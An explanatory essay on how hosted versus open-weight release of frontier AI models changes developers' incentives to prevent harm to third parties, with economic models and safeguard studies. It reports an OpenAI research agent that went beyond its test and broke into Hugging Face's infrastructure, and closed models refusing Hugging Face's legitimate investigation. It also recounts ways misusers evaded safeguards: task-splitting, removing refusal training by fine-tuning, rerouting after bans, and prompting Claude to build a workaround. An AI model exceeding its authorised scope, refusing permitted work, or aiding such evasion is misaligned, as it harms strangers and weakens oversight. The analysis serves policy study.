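# Who bears the cost of harm from frontier AI: developers' incentives under exclusive control and under open weights

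## Hosted models, published weights and harm to others

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time. A company that has trained one can keep it on its own computers and sell access, as the American company Anthropic does with its Claude models, or publish the model's files for anyone to download, as Moonshot AI of Beijing does with Kimi. Either way, some people will use the model to cause harm, and some of that harm will fall on people who neither built nor used it. How much of the harm becomes a cost to the developer may depend on who holds the files. Economists know this kind of problem from pollution and dangerous products.

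### What a developer publishes and what it keeps

Training software repeatedly has a language model predict the next piece of a text, measures the error, and slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, to reduce that error. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. They can also alter it, including which requests it will answer, through further training (fine-tuning), which takes far less data and computing power than the original training.

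A closed developer keeps the model's weights and runs the model on its own or its partners' machines. Customers send requests through a chat window or from their own software through an API, and they receive only the answers. This gives the developer exclusive control, meaning that it decides who may run the model, can watch what they do with it, and can change or withdraw it. An open-weight developer gives up this control by publishing the weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls the release of weights irreversible. A developer can stop further downloads through the official channels, but it cannot recall the copies that people already have and can pass on.

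There is a range of options between these two, which *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) treats as a gradient. Some closed developers let customers fine-tune a model through the API without giving them its weights. Others stagger publication. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and released the weights of its largest version 264 days later. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, so for eleven days it was in the same position as a closed developer. A company can also take different approaches with different models. OpenAI sells access to its best models and has published the weights of a smaller pair, gpt-oss.

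A model that anyone can download may still be too expensive to run. Solaiman and colleagues calculate that even a version of Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B with less precise numbers needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors for Kimi K3. Small models run on a personal computer, but for most people the practical way to use a very large one is to rent it from a company that hosts it.

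Such models are often called "open source", which is misleading because open-source software comes with the human-readable code needed to rebuild the program. Weights are the end product of training, and a developer can publish them while withholding the training data and training code, without which nobody can rebuild the model or fully check what went into it. Kapoor and colleagues therefore count a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if nothing else is released and the licence restricts how people use them. Solaiman and colleagues note that the field has no consensus on what "open source" means for AI. The weights matter most for harm because a person needs them to run or alter a model but doesn't need the training data or code.

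### One model, two routes

Take an invented case. A developer trains a model that writes good code and can also help someone break into a computer network.

Suppose first that the developer hosts the model. A software firm pays for API access, fine-tunes the model on its own programming manuals through the developer's service, and sells the result as a coding assistant. The firm is both a modifier (anyone who changes another developer's model) and a deployer (anyone who builds a model into a product or service and puts it to use). One subscriber uses the assistant to write an intrusion tool, breaks into a dental clinic's network and locks the patient records for ransom. The clinic and its patients have never dealt with the developer or the software firm. But every request the subscriber made passed through the developer's machines, and the developer earned money from it.

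Now suppose that the developer publishes the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A modifier unknown to the developer downloads them, trains away the model's tendency to decline requests for attack code, and uploads the altered copy under a new name. A hosting company, now the deployer, rents out the altered model by the hour. The attacker could instead run the copy at home, in which case the modifier, deployer and user may all be one person. Either way, the clinic loses its records. The developer saw none of the requests, may have earned nothing from them, and will probably learn of the attack from the news, if at all.

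Kapoor and colleagues note that a downloaded copy can run on the user's own hardware, a general cloud service, or a platform that specialises in hosting models. By default, the developer does not see how the copy is used in any of these places. A specialised host at least knows which models its customers run, so a developer and a host could arrange some monitoring.

The clinic's loss is a downstream harm, one that arises from the use, misuse or failure of a model after its developer has made it available. The victim is the same whether the model is hosted or its weights are published, but who could have noticed and interrupted the attack differs. How much a closed developer's monitoring and account bans achieve in practice is a separate question.

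### External cost and the cost share

Economists call a loss like the clinic's an external cost because it falls on people other than those who decide on the activity and profit from it. Suppose waste from a tannery kills $200,000 worth of fish a year at a fishery downstream, and a filter that would prevent this costs $50,000 a year. Together, the two businesses would be $150,000 a year better off with the filter. But the tannery's owner does not install it, because the tannery would pay for it and only the fishery would benefit.

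If a court makes the owner compensate the fishery in full, dirty water costs her $200,000 and the filter is cheaper. She has then internalised the cost, meaning that she bears a cost she causes and so counts it in her decisions. Partial compensation may not be enough. If she has to pay for a tenth of the damage, she owes $20,000 and still leaves the filter off. She will use the filter only if her share exceeds a quarter.

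Commey writes an AI developer's position in the same terms. A private developer chooses the release policy *r* that maximises

U(r) = π(r) − χ J(r)

Here π(r) is the developer's profit under that policy, and J(r) is the expected harm from it, with later harm counting for somewhat less. The cost share, χ (chi), is the fraction of expected harm that the developer bears as a cost. It runs from 0, where the developer pays for none of the harm, to 1, where it pays for all of it. The developer can bear this cost through damages, fines, lost customers, higher insurance premiums or its own repair bills. Expected harm is the size of a loss times its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $500 million loss counts as $500,000. A developer with a χ of 0.1 treats it as a $50,000 cost.

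The cost to society is the full $500,000 whatever the value of χ, because other people pay the part that the developer doesn't. Whenever χ is below 1, a safeguard can therefore be worth its price to society but not to the developer.

Commey uses a single χ for every release policy. This doesn't undermine the paper's formal results, which concern how the policies rank by social welfare, counting benefits as well as harms. But it leaves open the question that closed and open-weight developers dispute most, which is whether χ changes when the weights are published.

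A low χ also doesn't settle whether a developer will restrict too much or release too much. Benefits can be external too, such as the protection other people gain when defenders get a good model. As Commey points out, subscription revenue and control over customers are reasons to keep weights private whether or not anyone is safer for it, and a developer that ignores what defenders lose may restrict too much. A company that publishes weights to win users, or to lower the price of a rival's product, may release too much if the harm from misuse falls on strangers.

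### Who gets hurt, and how

The cost share is unlikely to be the same for every sort of harm.

Some harm falls on the paying customer, such as when a coding model deletes a company's database, or an AI legal assistant invents a precedent and the client loses a case. The customer knows who supplied the product, usually has a contract, and can switch to another supplier, so the developer can bear part of the loss even without a lawsuit. When someone downloads the weights for free, the developer has no subscription revenue to lose if that user leaves.

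Misuse harms people who have no relationship with the developer. The clinic in the example had no contract to enforce and was not a customer who could leave, and the harm came through a criminal's use of the model. Real misuse can also be caught before it harms anyone. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and it banned and reported accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* credits the discovery in part to the closed system on which Anthropic runs its models.

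A model can also harm strangers through actions that nobody authorised. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself with software tools, had broken into parts of its infrastructure. OpenAI's investigation, which Commey recounts, identified one of OpenAI's own research models as the main driver. The company had been testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and the agents went beyond the test. No customer had asked for the attack. OpenAI had not released the model, so this was not downstream harm in the strict sense, and Commey rightly warns against reading it as evidence for or against publishing weights. The incident does show that a model can harm strangers without anyone misusing it. If a released model did the same, whoever runs it would be best placed to stop it. That is the closed developer if the model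 is hosted, but a deployer or user whom the developer may never have met if it is downloaded.

### Where open-weight models stand

All of this matters because some downloadable models are strong. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest: Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). In the United States, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI have published weights. Moonshot announced its newest release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 24 October 2026, saying it had removed hacking-related material from the training data (The Straits Times, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). It published the weights on 4 November.

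*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent measurement, dated 3 December 2026, of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Raschka took each open-weight model's score on a general capability index and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before the measurement. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released; by this method, it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind at its release in July. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

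Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead averages the lag over a period. On its index, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by four months from January to late May 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The test is lenient because Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer better by a statistically significant margin. If the open-weight model must score higher, the lag is six months.

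The lag looks longer for hacking. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had examined the older GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two organisations use different tasks, so Epoch's later, larger figure does not prove that the gap has widened again.

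A model that lags by a few months can also be much less capable. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports a joint UK–US study in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. In April 2026, two closed models had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded, and AISI would not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them.

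The general figures probably make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. Epoch AI gives two reasons: open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers cannot tune them for, and closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable systems. *How far behind are open models*, from the team behind the private benchmark WeirdML, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though poor hosting of the open-weight models might explain some of that. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, in Tom's Hardware, reports an estimate that the gap could widen to up to nine months for Chinese models if American chip controls are effective and closed developers get better at preventing rivals from training on their models' output.

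If open models continue to trail closed ones by this much, the capabilities a closed developer guards today will probably be available in downloadable models within a year or so, even on the longer estimates of the lag. Does exclusive control, while it lasts, make a developer bear the harm that its models do to other people? When a developer publishes its weights, what happens to its spending on safety, and who pays for the harm?

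## What a developer can do about misuse after release

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists the powers a developer has when it keeps exclusive control of a model by hosting it: the developer can monitor use, limit it, investigate abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. It loses all of these powers over any copy that someone has downloaded. Toh and Jain want to keep the most capable models from being downloadable at all, but one can accept the list without sharing that view. The powers differ considerably in cost and effectiveness.

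### The powers of a closed developer

**Identity checks.** A developer that runs its own service can require customers to prove who they are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes checks on accounts that seem to be reselling access or operating from a country that Anthropic doesn't serve. The company can require proof of identity from these accounts and ban those that don't provide it. The checks cost money and may drive away customers, since some honest people will prefer a rival that doesn't ask. An open-weight developer can require registration before download, but one registered user can pass the files to everybody else. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and the weights leaked within about a week.

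A developer can monitor use of its model by keeping records of requests and answers and searching them for patterns that no single request would reveal. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and a few could also have served a weapons programme. The developer has to pay specialists to tell them apart. Monitoring also conflicts with privacy, and some customers use a "zero data retention" service, under which the provider keeps no record of what they send. The developer also has no records to search when people download the model and run it themselves.

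A **filter**, or classifier, is a second model that checks the main model's inputs and outputs and blocks whatever it scores as dangerous. Running it on every request uses computing power. It also blocks some legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when closed models refused to help it investigate the July break-in. A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave it out.

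**Account bans.** Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, July 2026), up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. The nearly eightfold rise is weak evidence of greater danger, because the totals combine serious misuse with breaches of commercial terms and regional rules, and one person can open many accounts. A ban costs the developer at most a subscription and works best against people who can't easily get another account. A developer can't ban people from using a downloaded model, because running it requires no account.

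**Updates.** The developer of a hosted model can quickly change it for all users. Anthropic added filters for weapons development after finding customers using Claude to write software for missiles and armed drones. The developer pays for the engineering and testing. An open-weight developer can publish a safer version, but it cannot replace the copies people already have, and anyone who wants the dangerous ability will keep the old one. Whatever Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, earlier copies of Kimi K3 remain unchanged.

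A developer with exclusive control of a model can stop serving it altogether. The developer then loses the revenue, and customers who have built products on the model must adapt them. A developer that has published a model's weights can withdraw them only by deleting the official download page.

Even a developer with full control of its model can only block misuse within its own service. Anthropic banned a subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, who had used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The system ran on the agency's own machines with a different, locally hosted model, so the ban stopped further engineering help from Claude but left the finished system running.

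### Anthropic's biological-misuse cases

The biological cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 are the best documented examples of these powers in use. In May its biological filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, so that it would spread more easily and evade immunity better. Research like this can lead to vaccines or to a more dangerous virus, and these applicants planned to do the work at a military institute.

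The filter had stopped every exchange on the subject, but Anthropic's investigators still traced the request to a platform that let dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service use AI models. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a zero-data-retention service to hide the content. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and told governments and the other AI companies affected.

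The operator was back within days. The platform's developer then routed biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer had presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its outputs.

Anthropic's control over its models did more to limit a researcher studying bird flu than a reseller's customer working on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, but filters on the stronger models restricted this person to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which is from the company's weakest class. Anthropic judges that the help those models gave was mainly clerical. The reseller's customer had the much stronger Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The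 filter allowed it because the proposal was about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one.

Two other researchers used Claude to study and redesign venoms and toxins, and the filter barely hindered them. Anthropic had built it to keep novices from making known weapons of catastrophic potential, and a filter broad enough to stop these two researchers would also have stopped people developing painkillers. Anthropic did ban them, but for using Claude from an unsupported region.

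All of this comes from Anthropic, which withholds the names of the countries and institutions, so outsiders cannot check much of it. Anthropic also sells the kind of controlled access that the cases seem to support. It doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm. A company that only wanted to advertise its safeguards would be unlikely to mention that the operator returned within days or that Claude wrote the workaround. Taken at face value, the cases suggest that a closed developer can notice misuse that nobody else would see, deny its best models to some of the people involved, and warn others, though keeping a determined group away for long seems much harder.

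### What an open-weight developer keeps

A developer that publishes its weights still decides what to train the model on, how to test it, when and under what licence to release it, and whether to run its own service.

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can test how dangerous someone could make the model by modifying it. OpenAI delayed its gpt-oss models in July 2025 for more safety tests, and before releasing them it trained a version to carry out malicious tasks. It concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) recounts this and adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. Such tests cost money, and nobody sets a common standard for them. They can also only inform the decision to publish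 the weights, which cannot be reversed.

A licence can forbid harmful uses, but to enforce it the developer has to know who broke it and be able to sue them. The licence may therefore restrain a company with a name and assets, but it won't restrain an extortionist.

Staged release gives a developer the powers of a closed developer until it publishes the weights. During the eleven days when Kimi K3 was available only as a hosted service, Moonshot could in principle have watched what people tried to do with it and decided not to publish. An open-weight developer that still runs its own service keeps these powers over that service's customers, but a customer it bans can go to another host or download the weights. Because so few people can run the largest models themselves, the hosting companies together may see much of how these models are used. No one has yet worked out how to use this information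 well, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists monitoring open-weight models after release among the field's unsolved problems.

The choice of training data is different from the rest because its effects travel with every copy.

### Safeguards built into the weights

Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and the released weights retain that training. But people who have the weights can remove it cheaply, and many do. CBS News reports more than 8,000 search results on Hugging Face for models altered in this way. Refusal training mostly changes a model's responses without removing its dangerous knowledge, so researchers have tried to keep that knowledge out from the start.

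In the main experiment, reported in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), changing only which documents the models saw. A keyword search flagged documents containing at least two suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". These made up about 8 per cent of the main training set. In the strictest version, the researchers dropped every flagged document. In a milder one, they ran a small classifier on the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those it classed as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used in training.

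The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions about "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. On the standard set of questions, always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, when guessing among four options should score 25. So they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

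The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid the added safeguards, but it did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models. People who modify a model for harmless purposes can therefore destroy an added safeguard without intending to.

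A safeguard that withstands fine-tuning for ten times as long still does not last very long. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is a modest amount, and that anyone able to fine-tune for a hundred steps could continue for thousands more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to undo the safeguard costs under $100 if the attacker already has suitable text. Getting that text may be the main obstacle. The dataset and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

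Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts supplied in the prompt. The filtered models did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. A safeguard added after training blocked this, but no combination of defenses that the researchers tried withstood supplied text and fine-tuning together. They point out, though, that a person who can find the right passage has less need of the model. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as a readiness to produce abuse.

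Later experiments have given mixed results. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, studied protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored almost all of the lost ability, using $47 to $79 of computing for the largest model. The sequences came from a public database, so data scarcity, which may protect a language model, offered little protection here.

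In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did more than filter the training data. Every 50 training steps, they also adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For a model of about 1 billion weights, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model's predictions of such text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as much. In the smallest model they tried, it was three times as much, so the method may work better still in larger models. It also made the model slightly worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. Even so, 2 million tokens is a tiny amount of text. This figure can't be compared with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two experiments measured different things on different models.

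The models in these studies are far smaller than the ones people worry about. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the largest model studied. None of the studies tested hacking, and it may be difficult to remove what a hacker needs to know without removing what a programmer needs to know. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most frontier developers already do some basic filtering. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that no developer had given precise details of what it removed or how well that worked. Filtering is cheap and probably worth doing, especially against casual misusers and people who modify a model carelessly, but a group with money, some skill and the right documents could undo it.

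### How closed control fails

Safeguards on hosted models also fail, though less completely. An Iranian group used free Claude accounts to develop malware, and Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. It refused less reliably when the group split the work into smaller tasks that each looked innocent. In another case, criminals stole a company's access key and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Identity checks do little against stolen keys because the account is in the rightful owner's name.

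A closed model's weights can also be stolen. A thief who copies them gets everything a downloader gets, and the developer loses all the powers described above over the stolen copy. The Llama leak took only one recipient sharing the files, but stealing weights that a developer has never given to anyone would take a break-in or a disloyal employee. Exclusive control therefore depends on the developer's security, which the developer also has to pay for.

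Rivals can copy much of what a model can do without having its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This is a standard technique when the owner agrees, but Anthropic says that seven Chinese companies have distilled Claude without permission since February 2026, through fake accounts and resellers. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

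These are one competitor's accusations against others, and we can't tell from the size of the traffic how much the copying helped. But Alibaba and Moonshot publish weights, so if the accusations are right, some of what Anthropic guards on its own service is already in models that anyone can download, without the safeguards. Anthropic adds that in its own research, a model trained on a frontier model's answers could gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the answers had little to do with those subjects.

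Safeguards make some difference. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's staff stopped trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills because its safeguards spoiled the results. They turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, whose safeguards they thought weaker. As with the biology platform, one developer's precautions partly shifted the problem to developers that had taken fewer.

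A closed developer can prevent some harm that an open-weight developer cannot, however much the open-weight developer cares about misuse, but having that ability doesn't give it a reason to use it. Anthropic, for example, could broaden its biological filter tomorrow, but it would lose some of the scientists who pay for Claude, and most of the people it protected would be strangers who pay it nothing. A closed developer may therefore find it cheaper not to look for misuse it could stop. How it uses its powers will depend partly on how much of the harm it has to pay for.

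## The argument that exclusive control makes developers bear the cost of harm

There is an economic argument that exclusive control gives a developer the motive to prevent harm as well as the means. It has three premises:

1. Whoever holds the weights can prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else.
2. Harm comes back to the holder as a cost, through damages, penalties, lost customers or lower prices.
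3. The cost that comes back is close to the whole harm.

If all three are true, the developer will spend about the right amount on safety without anyone telling it to. The right amount is reached when one more dollar spent on safety would prevent only a dollar of harm, and a developer that loses a dollar for every dollar of harm will stop there.

The reasoning comes from older work on accidents, land and pollution, which supports less of the argument than one might expect.

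### Who can prevent harm most cheaply

Premise 1 applies the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea of the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have avoided an accident at the lowest cost. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Hirschoff based a test for strict liability on this idea and compared it with Judge Learned Hand's test for negligence. Under Hand's test, a person is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented, so a court has to estimate both amounts. Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, the court only has to decide who was best placed to compare those amounts and act on the result. That party then pays for the accident, however careful it was.

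A closed developer often fits this description. It sees requests from many customers, knows what a filter costs and how much legitimate work it blocks, and can change the model for everyone at once. In the invented ransom case, thousands of clinics would each have to buy protection against an attack that one filter might stop.

But someone other than the developer can sometimes take the cheapest precaution. A clinic that keeps an offline copy of its records can restore them after any ransomware attack, whether or not the attacker used AI. A company whose access key has been stolen may notice unexpected charges before the developer notices unusual requests. Premise 1 is most plausible for misuse that shows up only across many requests, and for harms that potential victims can do little to protect themselves from, such as a new disease.

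The cost of a precaution also includes the useful work it prevents. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase 1960) called harm reciprocal, because stopping A from harming B harms A. A filter strict enough to stop every attacker would also stop some defenders, as Hugging Face found in July 2026. The developer is therefore the cheapest avoider only if its precautions remain cheaper than anyone else's after counting what those defenders lose.

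Even where premise 1 is true, premise 2 doesn't follow from it. Calabresi and Hirschoff were proposing where the law should put the cost of accidents. If the law leaves the cost of a harm with the victim, a developer can be the cheapest avoider of that harm and still pay nothing for it.

### What owners pay for without being told to

Ownership itself may make people bear the cost of the harm they cause. *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (Demsetz, 1967) makes the best-known case for this. Where anyone may hunt on a piece of land, each hunter takes too much game, because the others bear part of the cost of its disappearance. A single owner who can keep other people out bears that cost alone. Overhunting lowers the land's present value (what its future income is worth today), so the owner has a reason to limit hunting. He even has a reason to consider conditions after his death, because they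 affect what a buyer would pay him now.

Demsetz found support in anthropologists' studies of Indigenous hunters on the Labrador Peninsula. Before Europeans began buying furs, families hunted mostly for their own needs, and nobody owned hunting land. The fur trade made each animal more valuable and led to more hunting. By the eighteenth century, families around Quebec were marking out territories. Some hunted a different quarter of their land each year and kept a tract in the centre as a reserve. Hunters on the southwestern plains developed nothing similar, because the animals there had less commercial value and roamed over wide areas. A boundary would have been hard to enforce and would have protected little.

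In *The Economics of Welfare*, the English economist Arthur Pigou examined a related problem among tenant farmers. A tenant whose lease is about to end has little reason to look after the soil, since the landlord will get the benefit. He may take so much out of the land that it yields markedly less for years. Pigou distinguished an investment's private product, which goes to the investor, from its social product, which also includes what goes to everyone else. He discussed laws that compensate departing tenants for their improvements, and concluded that the gap between the two products closes completely only when the landowner is also the investor.

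Exclusive control closes this kind of gap. When a closed developer makes its model more reliable, customers pay the developer for the improvement, whereas hosting companies may collect much of the revenue when an open-weight developer does the same work.

Pigou, however, treated harm to outsiders as a separate problem. In his account, A provides a service to B for payment and incidentally harms other people, who cannot enforce compensation. Whether A owns or rents makes no difference to them. Demsetz recognised the same limit. A landowner who builds a dam takes account of the water he stores on his own land, but has no direct incentive to consider the fall in his neighbour's water level.

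The clinic is in the neighbour's position, but its case is worse in one respect. Overhunting destroys the owner's own game, whereas a criminal's use of a model does not damage the weights. They lose value to the developer only if a court, a regulator or customers respond to the attack in a way that reduces it. The developer's stake in any one model is also short-lived, since open-weight rivals tend to catch up within months. If a closed developer cares about the distant future, it is more likely to do so because of the value of the company and its name.

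Demsetz does give defenders of exclusive control a different argument, which is that it reduces the number of people one has to negotiate with. Suppose a farmer offers to pay an engineer to stop building a dam on land open to everyone. The engineer can promise to stop, but he can't promise that another engineer won't finish the dam, because he has no right to keep anyone out. If the land has a single owner, the farmer can settle the matter with that owner. Similarly, banks that fear a closed model's hacking skills can ask one company for a stricter filter. Nobody who holds a copy of published weights can make a promise on behalf of all the others. Exclusive control therefore has the real advantage of giving victims, regulators and courts somebody to approach, but someone still has to approach the developer and have the power to make it pay.

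### Bargaining with people who don't know they will be hurt

Coase showed that harm can affect a decision even when the law doesn't make anyone pay for it. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbour's land and eat crops worth $1 a ton. Two steers destroy three tons a year and three destroy six, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the rancher is liable, he pays $3 for keeping it. If he isn't, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to get rid of it, so keeping it means giving up $3. Either way, he keeps it only if it earns him more than $3. Liability changes how much money each man ends up with, but not the size of the herd.

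Applied to AI, this would mean that a developer takes harm into account whether or not it is liable, because potential victims would pay it to be careful. But this result assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase called very unrealistic. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema 2020) argues that Coase did not mean to offer a theorem at all, and that the costless bargains were "little more than a convenient fiction" he used to criticise Pigou's followers. Coase wrote that people must in reality find out whom to deal with, explain what they want, negotiate, draw up a contract, and check that the other side keeps to it. If this costs more than they would gain from the bargain, they leave things as they are, and the legal rights they started with affect how much harm occurs.

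If 5,000 clinics each face a 1-in-5,000 chance of losing $1 million to an attack carried out with a particular model, a safeguard that removes the danger is worth $200 to each clinic and $1 million to all of them. If the safeguard costs $400,000, a contribution of $80 from each clinic would pay for it. But each clinic would first have to learn that the danger exists, find the developer, agree on shares with 4,999 others, and make sure the safeguard stayed on. If that takes more than $120 of its manager's time, the deal isn't worth making. Each clinic would also rather let the others pay, since the safeguard would protect it anyway. Demsetz made much the same point about homeowners affected by a factory's smoke, who together might be willing to pay enough to reduce it but may find organizing too expensive.

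Some victims can't bargain because nobody, including the victims, knows who they will be. The clinic in the example doesn't know it will be attacked. Others may not exist yet. Demsetz observed that future generations have no living agent to make an offer for them. A landowner partly fills that role, because he can sell the land to future users, who will pay for land in good condition. No such sale links a developer to the people its model may harm in three years, most of whom will never buy anything from it.

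Coase noted that a landowner who controls a whole district doesn't need to bargain, because he already bears the effects of each activity on the others. Demsetz similarly pointed out that a rancher may buy the farm next door. A developer, though, can't buy every business that its customers might attack. For smoke that affects very many people, Coase thought government regulation might work better than bargaining or a merger. But he warned that officials make mistakes too, and that putting up with the harm sometimes costs least.

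Coase attributed three remedies for factory smoke to Pigou's followers: making the factory owner liable for the damage, taxing the smoke in proportion to the damage, or keeping factories out of residential districts. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) revives the tax for AI because the companies that cause harm usually aren't the ones that suffer it. All of these remedies require someone other than the developer to act, which would be unnecessary if exclusive control alone made developers bear the cost of harm to strangers.

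### How much of the harm has to come back

Premise 3 requires the developer to bear nearly all of the harm. A hypothetical example can show how much it matters if the developer bears only part of it.

Let *x* be what a developer spends on safety, in millions of dollars, and let the expected harm from its model be 100/(1 + *x*), also in millions. With no spending, expected harm is $100 million. The first million spent halves it to $50 million, the second reduces it to about $33 million, and each further million achieves less. For society, the best level of spending minimises the total of safety spending and harm:

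x + 100/(1 + x)

The developer counts only its cost share, χ, of the harm, so it minimises

x + 100χ/(1 + x)

An extra dollar of safety reduces harm by 100/(1 + *x*)² dollars, and the developer saves the fraction χ of that. It goes on spending until the saving is down to one dollar, which happens when 100χ = (1 + *x*)². Solving for *x* gives

x = 10√χ − 1

The results for four cost shares, in millions of dollars, are:

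| Cost share χ | Safety spending | Expected harm | Harm the developer pays for | Harm others pay for | Spending plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 19 |
| 0.64 | 7 | 12.5 | 8 | 4.5 | 19.5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 24 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 50 | 2 | 48 | 51 |

If a developer bears 64 per cent of the harm instead of all of it, the total cost to society is only half a million dollars higher, because the last two million dollars of safety spending prevent little more harm than they cost. Defenders of exclusive control therefore don't need premise 3 to be exactly true.

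With a low cost share, such as χ = 0.04, the developer spends only $1 million on safety. A second million would prevent almost $17 million of harm but save the developer only about $670,000. Harm is five times as high as it should be, yet the developer's total cost, including safety spending and its share of the harm, falls from $19 million to $3 million. In this example, a developer with a cost share of 1 per cent or less would spend nothing on safety.

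The figures depend on the invented formula. But whenever each extra dollar spent on safety prevents less harm than the one before, a developer that bears a smaller share of the cost of harm has less reason to spend.

A payment affects the developer's choice only if spending more on safety makes the payment smaller. Suppose the developer with a cost share of 0.04 must also pay the government a flat $10 million a year, whatever its models do. Its costs rise from $3 million to $13 million, but it still spends only $1 million on safety, because a second million wouldn't reduce the fee. A large payment alone therefore doesn't show that a developer has internalised much harm, since the developer might have paid just as much if it had been more careful.

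### When customers suffer the accidents

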